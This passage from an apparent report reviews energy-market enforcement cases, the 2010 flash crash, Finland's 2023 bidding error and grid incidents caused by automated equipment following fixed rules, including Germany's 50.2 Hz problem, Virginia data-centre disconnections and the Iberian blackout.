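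A person chose this strategy. McGuireWoods' *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators’ Failure to Provide Value* quotes an email in which a Terra-Gen vice president wrote that if CAISO called on the battery at high prices, "we will leave the market". The company later dismissed the vice president.

In April 2026 Terra-Gen agreed to pay a $4.95 million penalty and return the $681,007 with interest. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions* records that the company admitted the other violations but neither admitted nor denied market manipulation. The admitted violations include a misleading report to FERC about the company's compliance.

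The incentive would have been flawed even without the dishonest outage reports. The charge for leaving was lower than the cost of staying, so it did not cover what the grid lost. An optimiser that sought only profit and could choose when to disconnect would leave at the same moments without having to report anything false.

### When the reported state of charge affects the payment

When a battery owner in California bids for the next day, it can include a forecast of the battery's state of charge at midnight. CAISO's market software uses that forecast to decide which services the battery can provide. In two cases from 2024, FERC found that owners had submitted forecasts that did not match the state of charge they should have expected.

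The first case concerns the Vista battery, which can charge or discharge at 40 MW and holds 40 MWh. To provide 40 MW of regulation down, a battery must have room to charge at full power for an hour. At 85 percent charging efficiency, an hour of charging adds 34 MWh, so a battery with a usable limit of 38 MWh must start with 4 MWh or less stored.

On 33 days in the summer of 2022, Vista forecast that it would start the next day with 4 MWh or less. But it had also sold the opposite service, *regulation up*, for the last hour before midnight, and CAISO keeps a battery with that commitment at around 20 MWh. Vista therefore won contracts for the next morning that it did not have room to fulfil.

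CAISO's software then discharged the battery to make room for the regulation service. The rules required CAISO to pay Vista's asking price for that energy even when the market price was lower, through a payment called *bid cost recovery*. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) puts these payments at about $1,485,000, eight times the amount Vista earned from the regulation service itself (about $185,000).

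Vista returned the money and paid a $1 million penalty, but neither admitted nor denied the violation. CAISO has since changed the payment rule.

In the second case, the owners of the two Crimson batteries, which hold 800 and 600 MWh, often reported that the batteries would start the day with plenty of energy when they were nearly empty. On those days, the forecasts were on average 480 and 426 MWh too high. Before four outages, the owners also reported that a battery could hold no energy during the outage, although it did not need to be empty.

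CAISO's software treated these numbers as physical limits. It calculated that the batteries had to discharge energy before the outage, so it accepted their offers to sell, even at prices close to the maximum of $1,000 per MWh. Bid cost recovery then covered the difference between the offer price and the market price. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) puts this amount at $2,473,265 for the Crimson batteries, 88 percent of it from two days in January 2023. The owners returned the money and paid a $1 million penalty, also without admitting or denying the violations.

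Both cases are measurement failures, because the payment depended on a number that the seller supplied. FERC did not establish in either case whether a person or a program chose the numbers. At Crimson, an optimisation contractor helped develop the bids, a second company submitted them to CAISO, and a third handled the outage reports. The owners' later corrections to communication and training are consistent with either a mistake or a deliberate plan.

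Software could easily produce the same result. A bid includes the starting charge, the price and the quantity. An optimiser can choose the price and quantity, but it should treat the starting charge as a fixed forecast. If a programmer let it choose the starting charge too, it would search for the value that earned the most, and the owner would submit false information without anyone intending to.

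### Controllers that followed an old rule

Fixed software certainly caused the problem in a fourth California case. The energy company NextEra ran several plants where solar panels and a battery share one grid connection. At the McCoy plant, for example, 250 MW of solar and a 230 MW battery share a connection limited to 250 MW. When the combined output neared the limit, the controllers cut the battery's output but not the solar panels'.

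CAISO had allowed this until December 2021, when it banned the practice for batteries while they were providing ancillary services. NextEra did not notice the change or update its software. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) for these plants counts 3,835 five-minute intervals, or about 320 hours, in which the batteries departed from CAISO's instructions.

NextEra admitted the violations, returned $381,724 and paid a $105,000 penalty. The controllers did what their programmers had intended, but the rule they followed was out of date. The case fits none of the three gaps neatly, but the pricing gap is the closest because the old rule gave no value to the battery power that the company had promised to CAISO.

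NextEra's penalty was less than a third of the revenue it returned, while Terra-Gen's was about seven times its profit. The difference is consistent with FERC treating deliberate conduct as more serious, but Terra-Gen's earlier rule violations may also explain it.

### Buying more power to inflate a baseline

The Rumford paper mill in Maine is a well-known real case of baseline inflation. The mill normally generated much of its own electricity. When it joined a demand response programme in New England in 2007, it ran its generator less and bought more power from the grid while the programme was measuring its baseline.

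Suppose a paper mill uses 100 MW, of which it normally generates 90 MW and buys 10 MW. If it cuts its generation to 50 MW on the baseline days, it buys 50 MW, and the programme records that as normal. When it turns the generator back up, its purchases fall to 10 MW and the programme pays it for a 40 MW reduction, even though its paper machines have used 100 MW throughout.

Because event days did not count towards a new baseline, inflating the baseline over a few days could lead to months of payments. In 2013 Rumford agreed with FERC to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million.

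People chose this behaviour, but a program that controlled the generator and planned over the whole season could also find it, without falsifying any meter readings.

Demand response fraud does not always involve baselines. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* describes an investigation into whether the aggregator Voltus and its co-founder Gregg Dixon registered customers without their knowledge. Voltus agreed to pay about $18 million and Dixon $1 million, and neither admitted nor denied the violations. Even with a perfect baseline, the capacity is not real if customers have not agreed to reduce their use.

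### Fifteen cents for a refrigerator

The largest case concerns electricity savings that would have happened anyway. *Capacity markets* pay firms for committing to supply power in the future or reduce the need for it. PJM, the system operator for a region from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, used to let firms in its capacity market sell the savings from efficient appliances.

American Efficient bought sales records from retailers and manufacturers and used them to claim the energy savings from the products sold. In one FERC example, a customer bought a $10,619 refrigerator from Home Depot. American Efficient paid Home Depot 15 cents for the record of the sale and offered the refrigerator's energy savings to PJM. The customer had no contract with American Efficient and did not know about the claim.

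The company did this for more than a billion products. Over 11 years it sold more than 20 gigawatts of capacity, an average of nearly 2 gigawatts a year, and received about $500 million from PJM. Customers had bought some of the products before American Efficient had any agreement with the seller. In some years, these products made up about a third of the capacity it sold in a particular market.

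The refrigerator may well have used less electricity than a standard model, as American Efficient calculated. But the payment of 15 cents to the shop is unlikely to have changed what the customer bought. A better meter would not have solved this problem, because it could not show what the customer would have bought without the programme.

In April 2026 FERC ordered the company and its affiliates to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. FERC found that they did not have the rights to the savings and that the programme was not designed to cause any. It also found that they had manipulated the markets by misleading the system operators. For example, they did not tell PJM how small the payments to retailers were, or that two other system operators had disqualified them.

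American Efficient denies breaking the law. It told Utility Dive that PJM had reviewed and approved its participation more than 30 times in ten years. The case is mainly one of fraud if American Efficient hid the facts that mattered, as FERC found, but the problem would be largely in the payment rule if PJM had understood the business and approved it. A court may have to decide, because FERC must sue if a penalty remains unpaid after 60 days (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion*, 2026). FERC still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

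### A software update at Hornsdale

Hornsdale, a large Tesla-built battery in South Australia, was paid to stand ready to respond when the grid's frequency changed suddenly. Until something goes wrong on the grid, a battery that cannot respond properly earns the same as one that can.

In October 2019 a coal unit in Queensland failed, and Hornsdale delivered less than it had offered. The Australian Energy Regulator took the owner to court over offers made between July and November that year. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered a penalty of A$900,000.

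The cause appears to have been a Tesla update to the battery's firmware, the software built into its controls. If so, nobody chose to deliver less; the update changed what the battery could do, but the bids were still based on its earlier capability.

### Who or what made the choice

| Case | Who or what chose the behaviour | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Re-trading by British batteries | Mostly algorithms, with some input from traders | Pricing |
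| Re-trading by British pumped storage | Not established | Pricing |
| Terra-Gen | A vice president | Pricing |
| Vista | Not established | Measurement |
| Crimson | Not established | Measurement |
| NextEra | Fixed software with an outdated rule | Closest to pricing |
| Rumford | People | Measurement |
| American Efficient | Executives | Measurement |
| Hornsdale | Apparently fixed software after an update | Measurement |

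No regulator identified a learned agent in any of these cases. This is only weak evidence that learned agents behave well, because investigators can prove intent more easily when a person made the decisions. The Terra-Gen case relied partly on a vice president's emails. If an optimiser had made the same decisions, there might have been no such emails, and investigators would have had to examine its objective and the actions it was allowed to take.

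The coordination gap is also missing from the table. Enforcement cases usually concern what one firm did, so they would rarely reveal harm that arises only when many firms act at once.

CAISO's market monitor referred all four California cases to FERC. The monitor can compare what an owner reported with how the battery behaved, but NextEra's controllers had been breaking the new rule for more than a year before the monitor referred that case in April 2023.

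## Erroneous orders and flash crashes in automated trading

NextEra's controllers broke a rule for more than a year before the market monitor referred the case. Automated trading can also go wrong within minutes. The best-known example is the 2010 flash crash in US shares, in which regulators could reconstruct the trading almost second by second.

### A selling rule that ignored the price

A *flash crash* is a very fast fall in prices followed by an almost equally fast recovery. By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices had lost over 4 percent. They then fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded nearly as quickly, according to the official summary quoted by TraderPlanet.

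The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their findings that September. Their account begins with a large investor that decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in the market. E-mini contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that press reports widely identified the investor as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the algorithm it used, which sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

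Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb. The proxy usually works, because heavy trading tends to mean that there are plenty of buyers. The official findings describe how it failed:

1. The algorithm started at 14:32. Fast automated traders, which hold contracts only briefly, bought many of the contracts it sold.
2. From 14:41 these traders sold what they had accumulated, largely to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
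3. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few lasting buyers had arrived.
4. The E-mini price fell 3 percent in four minutes and then another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. Firms that trade the same index in several markets spread the fall to shares.
5. At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price recovered.

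Many automated share-trading systems had meanwhile shut themselves off. With few buyers and sellers left, more than 300 securities changed hands in over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their value moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

A simple model shows how strong the loop between volume and selling can become. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells leads to r trades, including its own sale. If V(t) is the total volume in minute t, then

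V(t+1) = 10,000 + 0.09 × r × V(t)

The number of lasting buyers is the same in all of the following cases. If every buyer keeps the contract, r is 1 and the algorithm settles at about 990 sales a minute. If fast traders pass each contract along so that r is 5, it settles at about 1,600. If r is 10, it eventually sells 9,000 a minute, and if r is above about 11, the volume grows without limit.

The algorithm followed its fixed rule exactly, so the failure was in the specification. The owner presumably wanted a reasonable price, but the rule covered only volume. On one day in the previous 12 months, the same investor had sold at least as many contracts using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, and this one took about 20 minutes. A learning agent rewarded for staying close to 9 percent of volume would have learned to do the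 same thing.

### How much of the crash did the algorithm cause?

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the investor's sales made up less than 9 percent of trading while they lasted, and that prices were already falling. The official figures partly support this. The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price hit bottom, and it sold the rest while the price was rising. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, also concluded that there was no single culprit, and in *Crash Cart* (2010) he points to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the sale began.

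In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. They said his orders had contributed to the 2010 flash crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. But he had done the same on many other days without causing a crash. In a 2017 paper, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell, which suggests that their ordinary strategies could not cope with such heavy selling.

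The selling rule was clearly flawed, but it is unclear how much it contributed to the crash. If the false orders contributed a great deal, the crash was partly due to manipulation, though the feedback between the algorithm and the fast traders would still have made it worse.

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a deployment error, not a badly specified objective. It had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an obsolete program that Knight never meant to run, and the new system switched it on. The program kept sending orders without recording that earlier ones had been filled, and made over 4 million trades.

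### A thousandfold mistake in Finland

The closest thing to a flash crash in electricity happened in a daily auction on the Nord Pool exchange. On 23 November 2023, the energy firm Kinect Energy offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW in Finland for every hour of the next day, as Nord Pool's *Regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023) records. Finland was using about 11,000 MW at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023).

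The power Kinect offered did not exist, and its asking price was −€500 per MWh, the lowest the auction allows, which amounts to selling at any price. Like the algorithm of 2010, the bid specified a quantity but set no useful limit on the price. Argus Media's *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023) reports that the price stayed at −€500 for ten hours, from 14:00 to midnight, and averaged −€203.40 over the day. The other fourteen hours therefore averaged about €8. The Nordic average was €35.28.

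Kinect at first blamed an internal system error. Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?* reported that Kinect later told the Finnish regulator that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's forecast output by 1,000. A stand-in trader who did not know about the error then sent the bid. Kinect had meant to buy power that day. If a firm's customers need 50 MW and its wind farm should produce 6 MW, for example, the firm has to buy 44 MW. If the wind farm's output is entered as 6,000 MW instead, the same calculation results in a sale of 5,950 MW.

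Before publishing the documents, the regulator removed the details of how the error arose. The order was wrong by a factor of 1,000, which is the difference between a kilowatt and a megawatt, and an industry representative wondered whether somebody had confused the two units.

This did not require a bad objective in either the software or the auction. By the rough test given earlier, the mistake was not a specification failure, because the bid was untrue. But it could have caused one, since every controller that correctly followed the false price would have made the grid's position worse.

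The auction had matched demand with supply that did not exist, so real power stations had failed to sell their output for the afternoon and evening. At −€500, they would have had to pay to keep producing. Finland's account to other EU governments, *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (Council of the EU, 2023), describes the fear that the stations would shut down and leave the country with a huge shortage. The negative price also gave consumers a strong reason to use more electricity, and consumption that Friday reached its highest level of the year.

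The system operator, Fingrid, had to persuade firms not to follow the price. Fingrid's *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices* (2023) warned that the price no longer guided production and consumption correctly, and asked firms to trade again in the intraday market. Generators stayed ready to run and offered power there at about €70 to €80 per MWh, although the rules allowed prices close to €10,000. Kinect bought back nearly everything it had sold, and the shortage did not occur.

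Kinect reportedly lost about €50 million. The published prices account for most of that. Selling 139,000 MWh at an average of −€203.40 per MWh costs about €28 million, and buying it back at €75 per MWh costs another €10 million. Some of the later purchases may have been more expensive.

The power exchanges refused to correct the bid, even though the Finnish government put it at about 100 times the normal size. In December 2025 the regulator found that Kinect had broken the EU ban on market manipulation and proposed a fine to Finland's Market Court, according to *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) from ACER, the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators. The finding does not mean that Kinect intended to deceive anyone. Fingrid's *Market Surveillance Webinar* (2025) explains that the EU definition of manipulation does not mention intent, so an honest mistake can qualify if it sends a misleading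 signal.

### Algorithm errors on European power exchanges

Automated trading is now normal in European electricity markets. On EPEX, one of the largest power exchanges, automated systems accounted for 44 percent of traded volume in 2020 and 70 percent in 2024. ACER shows that the number of orders per completed trade has also risen steadily in continuous intraday trading.

Documented algorithm errors are much harder to find. ACER's review describes no case in which a faulty algorithm, or a loop between algorithms, crashed an intraday price. In *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*, the Dutch competition and energy regulator ACM warns of a "robot battle" in which two algorithms end up sending misleading signals about supply and demand. ACM gives this as an example of what firms must prevent and does not describe an actual case.

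The clearest case involving software was deliberate, according to the Spanish regulator, which in 2024 sanctioned three firms for using bots to flood the intraday exchange with orders during 2022 and early 2023. Most of the orders allegedly lacked details they needed to be valid. The exchange queued orders first come, first served, and the regulator said the flood was meant to slow its computers so that the firms' genuine offers would reach the front. Those offers could then take the highest-priced buy orders when new capacity on the link to France became available. The decisions were open to appeal.

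The queue rule was a poor proxy because it rewarded arriving first instead of offering the best price. The exchange has since changed it to favour the best price. A learning agent with access to the same orders could also have found the tactic, but nothing in ACER's account suggests that these bots learned it.

In other cases, an order was wrong but no algorithm is known to have been involved. Lithuania's energy regulator fined the country's system operator, Litgrid, €21,500 for an order that created a shortage and pushed up the price of balancing energy (NERC, 2026). *REMIT fine in Lithuania* (Aviv, 2026) describes the order as an erroneous sale in 2022. In October 2026, Estonia's competition authority fined Futugrid Technologies €16,000 for market manipulation (Äripäev, *Energiamüüja sai turuhinnaga manipuleerimise eest trahvi*, 2026). GRIP, a compliance news service, says the firm had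 bid −€9,999 per MWh. It is unclear whether a person or a program chose that number.

One of Fingrid's surveillance cases involves Boliden Odda, a Norwegian zinc producer. In October 2021 the company sold the system operator promises to cut its consumption, but its plant had stopped for maintenance and had nothing to cut. When the company realised this, it raised its asking price so the operator would not call on it. It paid a penalty of 5 million kroner, about €400,000. People made these decisions. The company told the news service Montel that the mistake was unintentional.

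The same material uses a hypothetical battery as guidance on when an operator may ask more than the direct cost of discharging. Suppose the operator of a 10 MW battery expects to earn €150 per MW in the day-ahead and intraday markets, or €140 from balancing energy if it commits the battery to the system operator. The battery operator may ask €10 per MW for that commitment, because that is the income it gives up. An arbitrary margin on top does not justify a higher price. Software that overestimates future prices would inflate the €10, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the bad forecast from deliberate withholding.

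There is no documented case of a learning agent causing a power price crash. The Finnish error began with a person, and the law firm Bird & Bird says in *Are you ready for REMIT II?* that the erroneous orders known by 2024 appeared to involve human trading. ACM found that most algorithms in Dutch energy trading followed rules that traders set themselves, and that self-learning ones were only slowly appearing. ACM relied on interviews and a survey, and did not inspect the systems.

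Such a case could easily be missing from the public record. Of 21,169 firms on the EU register of energy traders, only 671 had declared that they use algorithmic trading, a number ACER considers far too low. Until October 2027, ACER will not receive data on which algorithm placed an order, so a regulator that sees a strange price in the trading data will often have to ask the firm what produced it.

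### What differs in a power market

A day-ahead auction prevents the feedback loop of 2010 because it collects all the bids and calculates the prices together, so no program can react to another's trade. But this also means nobody can see the price falling and step in to buy, and in Finland the mistake became visible only in the result. Continuous intraday trading is more like the share market, and a selling rule tied to volume could set off the same loop there.

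Price limits contain the financial damage. Kinect sold about 58,000 MWh during the ten worst hours in Finland, which cost it €29 million at −€500 per MWh. At −€10,000, the same volume would have cost nearly €580 million. The price of balancing energy did fall to −€10,000 per MWh one night in June 2025, when Finland had so much surplus power that Fingrid used every available bid to reduce it, as Fingrid's *Significant Surplus in Finland's Electricity System During the Night* (2025) reports. That surplus was real, so an extreme power price alone does not show that an order was wrong.

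But a price limit does not limit volume. The 5,787 MW that Kinect sold was more than three times the output of Finland's largest reactor, Olkiluoto 3. A mistake can also cause the price limits to change. Under European rules, a price close to the floor starts a procedure for reviewing the floor, and SEMOpx's *Harmonized Minimum and Maximum Clearing Price* (2023) confirms that the false Finnish price started this procedure.

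Electricity differs from shares mainly because it must be delivered at a set time. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because investors could wait and shares were worth much the same afterwards, but people keep using electricity while its market is paused. Finland escaped a shortage partly because the auction takes place the day before delivery, which left firms most of a day to trade before the −€500 hours began. If the same mistake had occurred just before gate closure, Fingrid would have had to cover it with reserves, which would probably have been too small.

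Power trades are also harder to cancel than share trades. When an exchange cancels a share sale, the seller gets the shares back, but by the time somebody questions a power trade, a generator may have shut down and a factory may have moved its shift. Cancelling the payment would not undo either decision. Finland still wanted exchanges to be able to correct obvious errors, and the case for correcting them is strongest in the hours before anyone has acted on the price.

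A program trading for a battery can buy and sell the same intraday contract hundreds of times, because only the final position matters at delivery, but the battery can deliver its stored energy only once. If the program mistakenly sells 150 MWh from the hypothetical 100 MWh battery and nobody corrects the position, the battery runs empty and somebody else has to supply the missing 50 MWh.

A battery that works correctly can still do harm if it responds to a false price. If the price were −€500/MWh from 14:00, the same battery would charge at its full 50 MW and be full by 16:00, earning €50,000. Ten of them would add 500 MW of demand during what could have been a serious shortage. Once full, they could supply power in the evening, but with the false price in place they would have no incentive to discharge until midnight.

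## Grid incidents in which automated equipment acted together

If ten batteries respond to the same price, a false price can make them all act wrongly at once. Frequency and voltage are also shared signals, and they reach far more equipment. Solar panels, wind turbines and data centres have controls that measure these signals and automatically disconnect the equipment when a reading passes a limit.

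Official investigators have studied several cases in which most of the automated equipment did what its settings required and put the grid at risk. They reported no evidence that AI was involved. The controls followed fixed rules that engineers or regulators had written, often years earlier.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Requirements from 2005 and 2006 made small German generators switch off immediately if grid frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, according to Döring of the consultancy Ecofys. The requirements applied to low-voltage networks, where most rooftop solar panels connect.

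The rule protected people from wires they wrongly assumed were dead. If a fault cuts a street off from the main grid, its solar panels can keep the wires live, and an unusual frequency is a sign that this has happened. But a single threshold shared by a large number of units can endanger the whole interconnected system, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators.

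Solar power was negligible when the rule began. By 2011, about 9,000 MW of it could have switched off together on a sunny day, but the reserve for the whole continental grid could cover only 3,000 MW. Both figures come from *Grid-related ancillary services*, published by Germany's economy ministry (BMWi).

At midday on 4 May 2012, frequency was around 50.1 Hz in normal operation. ENTSO-E calculated that a sudden loss of 2,000 MW of demand, for example if a cable exporting power to Britain failed, could have raised it to 50.2 Hz. Solar panels would then have cut 9,000 MW of generation in response to a surplus of roughly 2,000 MW, leaving a shortage of about 7,000 MW. Price-following batteries can overshoot in the same way.

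ENTSO-E simulated what could happen even after Germany and Italy had finished changing their equipment. In the simulation, on a day with very low demand and strong sun, 6,253 MW of small generators disconnected at 50.2 Hz. Frequency then fell through several lower thresholds, where more generators disconnected, including over 5,000 MW at 49.5 Hz. Frequency ended near 49 Hz, where the grid automatically cuts off some customers. The sequence took well under a minute.

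At 50.2 Hz the grid has a surplus, so switching off generation is the right response, but far too much would switch off. The lower thresholds were dangerous because they would switch off generation when the grid was already short of power. BMWi cites a study that found 27,000 MW of German wind, biomass and other plants would shut down at 49.5 Hz.

### Changing 315,000 solar systems

*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by FNN, a German technical body for network operators, estimated that about 315,000 solar systems needed new settings. Changing them would cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. Most needed a site visit, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems much larger than 100 kW. FNN expected the work to take three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month. Systems up to 10 kW were exempt.

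An ordinance made the changes compulsory from July 2012, and network operators paid for them. *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (pv magazine, 2014) reports that two years later the work was well advanced but behind schedule, partly because so many owners, installers and manufacturers had to cooperate.

FNN recommended two kinds of fix, the better of which replaces the cut-off with a gradual reduction in output. If each inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid, cut its output by 4 percent for every 0.1 Hz above 50.2 Hz, a fleet producing 9,000 MW would lose 360 MW at 50.3 Hz.

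The simpler fix keeps the sudden cut-off but gives different types of inverter different thresholds. FNN expected to use it for about two thirds of the systems, about 5,000 MW in total. If this capacity were spread evenly over ten thresholds, only 500 MW would switch off at each. However, inverters of the same type would still switch off together, so the most common type would determine the largest sudden loss.

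### Three voltage dips in Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres there drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review*. This NERC is not the Lithuanian regulator mentioned earlier, which has the same initials.

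It began when a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's protection disconnected it within a fraction of a second. Because many faults clear by themselves, the line was set to reconnect automatically up to three times from each end. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused further dips in voltage:

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Cause |
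|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | One end makes its last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end makes its last attempt |

During each dip, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, for less than 0.07 seconds.

Data centres have backup systems that switch the computers to batteries as soon as voltage drops, and most switch them back when it recovers. Some sites also count the dips and, typically after three within one minute, move to backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy.

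The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. Other sites had backup systems that use a flywheel and a diesel engine, which typically need somebody to switch the load back even after a single dip.

The line's rule is meant to restore supply quickly, while the data centres' rule is meant to protect servers from an unreliable supply. If the line had waited slightly more than a minute between rounds of reconnection attempts, no site would have counted more than two dips in any one minute. NERC advises planners to consider this when they configure automatic reconnection.

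Grid frequency rose from 60 Hz, the North American standard, to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above its nominal level because the lines were carrying less power, and operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that supports voltage. NERC considered neither rise dangerous. It was more concerned that operators had not expected the loss, because they had traditionally planned for losing large power stations rather than large customers.

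### The Level 3 alert and a bigger event

NERC set up a task force on large loads the following month (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan*, 2026). Another 1,500 MW of load disconnected in the same area in February 2025. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) examines similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. This was only the third in its history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven "essential actions":

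- **Data:** collect each site's protection settings, including when it disconnects and reconnects.
- **Studies:** check whether an ordinary fault could make many sites disconnect together.
- **Changes:** review a site again if it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
- **Testing:** test new sites with their computers installed and running.
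- **Protection:** correct problems on the network and help customers' equipment stay connected during ordinary faults.
- **Recording:** install devices that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
- **Communication:** establish direct contact between control rooms and data centres.

Despite the name, these actions are not compulsory, although a headline in Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency* says the alert "mandates action". Companies only had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer questions about their progress by 3 August, and there is no penalty for ignoring the seven actions. The alert went to network companies and system operators rather than data centres, which NERC does not yet regulate.

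A much larger event occurred before the August deadline, on the morning of 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM, the region's system operator, reports that about 3,800 MW of data centre load disconnected, the most it has ever experienced.

This time the data centres disconnected in two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. These figures add up to more than PJM's total, and PJM does not explain the difference. PJM reduced generation and brought the balance back within its permitted range in nine minutes. The chair of its operating committee said the data centres were "disconnecting too early", since the network had cleared the fault correctly.

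Six days before the event, FERC had ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. PJM expects the requirements for staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances to follow in 2027.

### An oscillation from a solar plant

Equipment can also disturb the grid while it stays connected. An inverter measures the voltage where it connects and adjusts its output, which changes the voltage it measures next. At the end of a long line, the same adjustment changes the voltage more. The controller may then overcorrect repeatedly, like the battery fleet with k above 1. Settings that work well on one part of the network can therefore be unstable on another.

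Singer explains in *Inverter performance problems in PV power plants* that the risk is greater at large solar plants, where hundreds or thousands of inverters work side by side, often far from cities.

Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, half an hour before Spain's blackout, power on the Iberian grid began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds and kept swinging for five minutes. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final official report, says investigators traced the swings to instability in converters, a class of equipment that includes inverters, in one area of southern Spain.

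Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, had earlier identified the source as a solar plant in Badajoz producing 250 MW, according to Hackaday's *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula Blackout* (2025). Modern Power Systems reports that a Spanish government committee also concluded that the first oscillation began at a single facility. Power Magazine's account does not attribute it to one wrong setting or a software update, so the plant's settings may have been within the rules.

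Operators cut exports and reconnected lines, which damped this oscillation and a slower one that followed but also raised the voltage. The final report does not classify the oscillations as a direct cause of the blackout, but they helped create the conditions for it.

Evidence on batteries is weaker. Slides in Reactive Technologies' *Oscillations* (2026) describe how Britain's NESO investigates oscillations caused by misconfigured equipment, such as batteries with incorrect inverter settings. Finding and disconnecting a faulty unit used to take two to three months and now takes two to three hours. According to the slides, every update to controller software also carries risk. Reactive Technologies sells the monitoring system involved and gives no details of any particular battery, so the slides are weak evidence of how often such faults occur.

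### Fixed settings in the Iberian blackout

The blackout itself had no single cause, but plants that followed fixed settings and schedules made the voltage rise faster.

Alternating current involves both power that does useful work and *reactive power*, which flows back and forth and affects voltage. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Spain's rules required renewable plants to keep a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power, called a *fixed power factor*, whatever the voltage was. Agora Energiewende's *The Iberian Blackout* traces this requirement to a 2014 royal decree.

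Large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 MW in the 48 seconds after 12:32, when voltage was already climbing. If plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, such a cut raises the voltage further. For example, plants that absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW they produce would absorb 100 fewer units after a 500 MW cut.

Plants cut output for several reasons, including changes in their market schedules. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that some could do so with no limit on speed, and that their changes could affect voltage about as abruptly as switching network equipment on or off. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that schedule changes on the hour have contributed to oscillations. Iberdrola and Endesa, which have power plants in Spain, paid for that review.

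Then plants began to disconnect to protect themselves from high voltage. A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW followed near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW elsewhere within the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

Some of these plants had set their protection to trip below the regulatory limits, according to pv magazine. But even a plant with correct settings had little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. By the rough test given earlier, the narrow margin and the fixed power factor were specification failures, but a protection setting that broke the rules was not.

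Data from two inverter manufacturers show that household solar panels also disconnected as voltage on the main network rose. Neither the system operator nor the local network companies could monitor most of these panels.

### A rule for one device, copied thousands of times

One solar system that switches off at 50.2 Hz is harmless, and so is one data centre that moves to backup power after three voltage dips. As with the battery fleet, the danger depends on how many others follow the same rule, and that number can change long after an engineer has tested a single device. This coordination gap can arise even when the equipment isn't optimising anything or responding to a market price.

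Equipment owners often have little reason to fix the problem. A data centre that stays connected through a severe voltage dip risks damaging its own servers, while everyone on the grid benefits. If it disconnects, it mostly pays for diesel to run its backup generators. In Germany and Spain, the authorities had written the harmful rules, so even owners who cared about the grid would have had to follow them.

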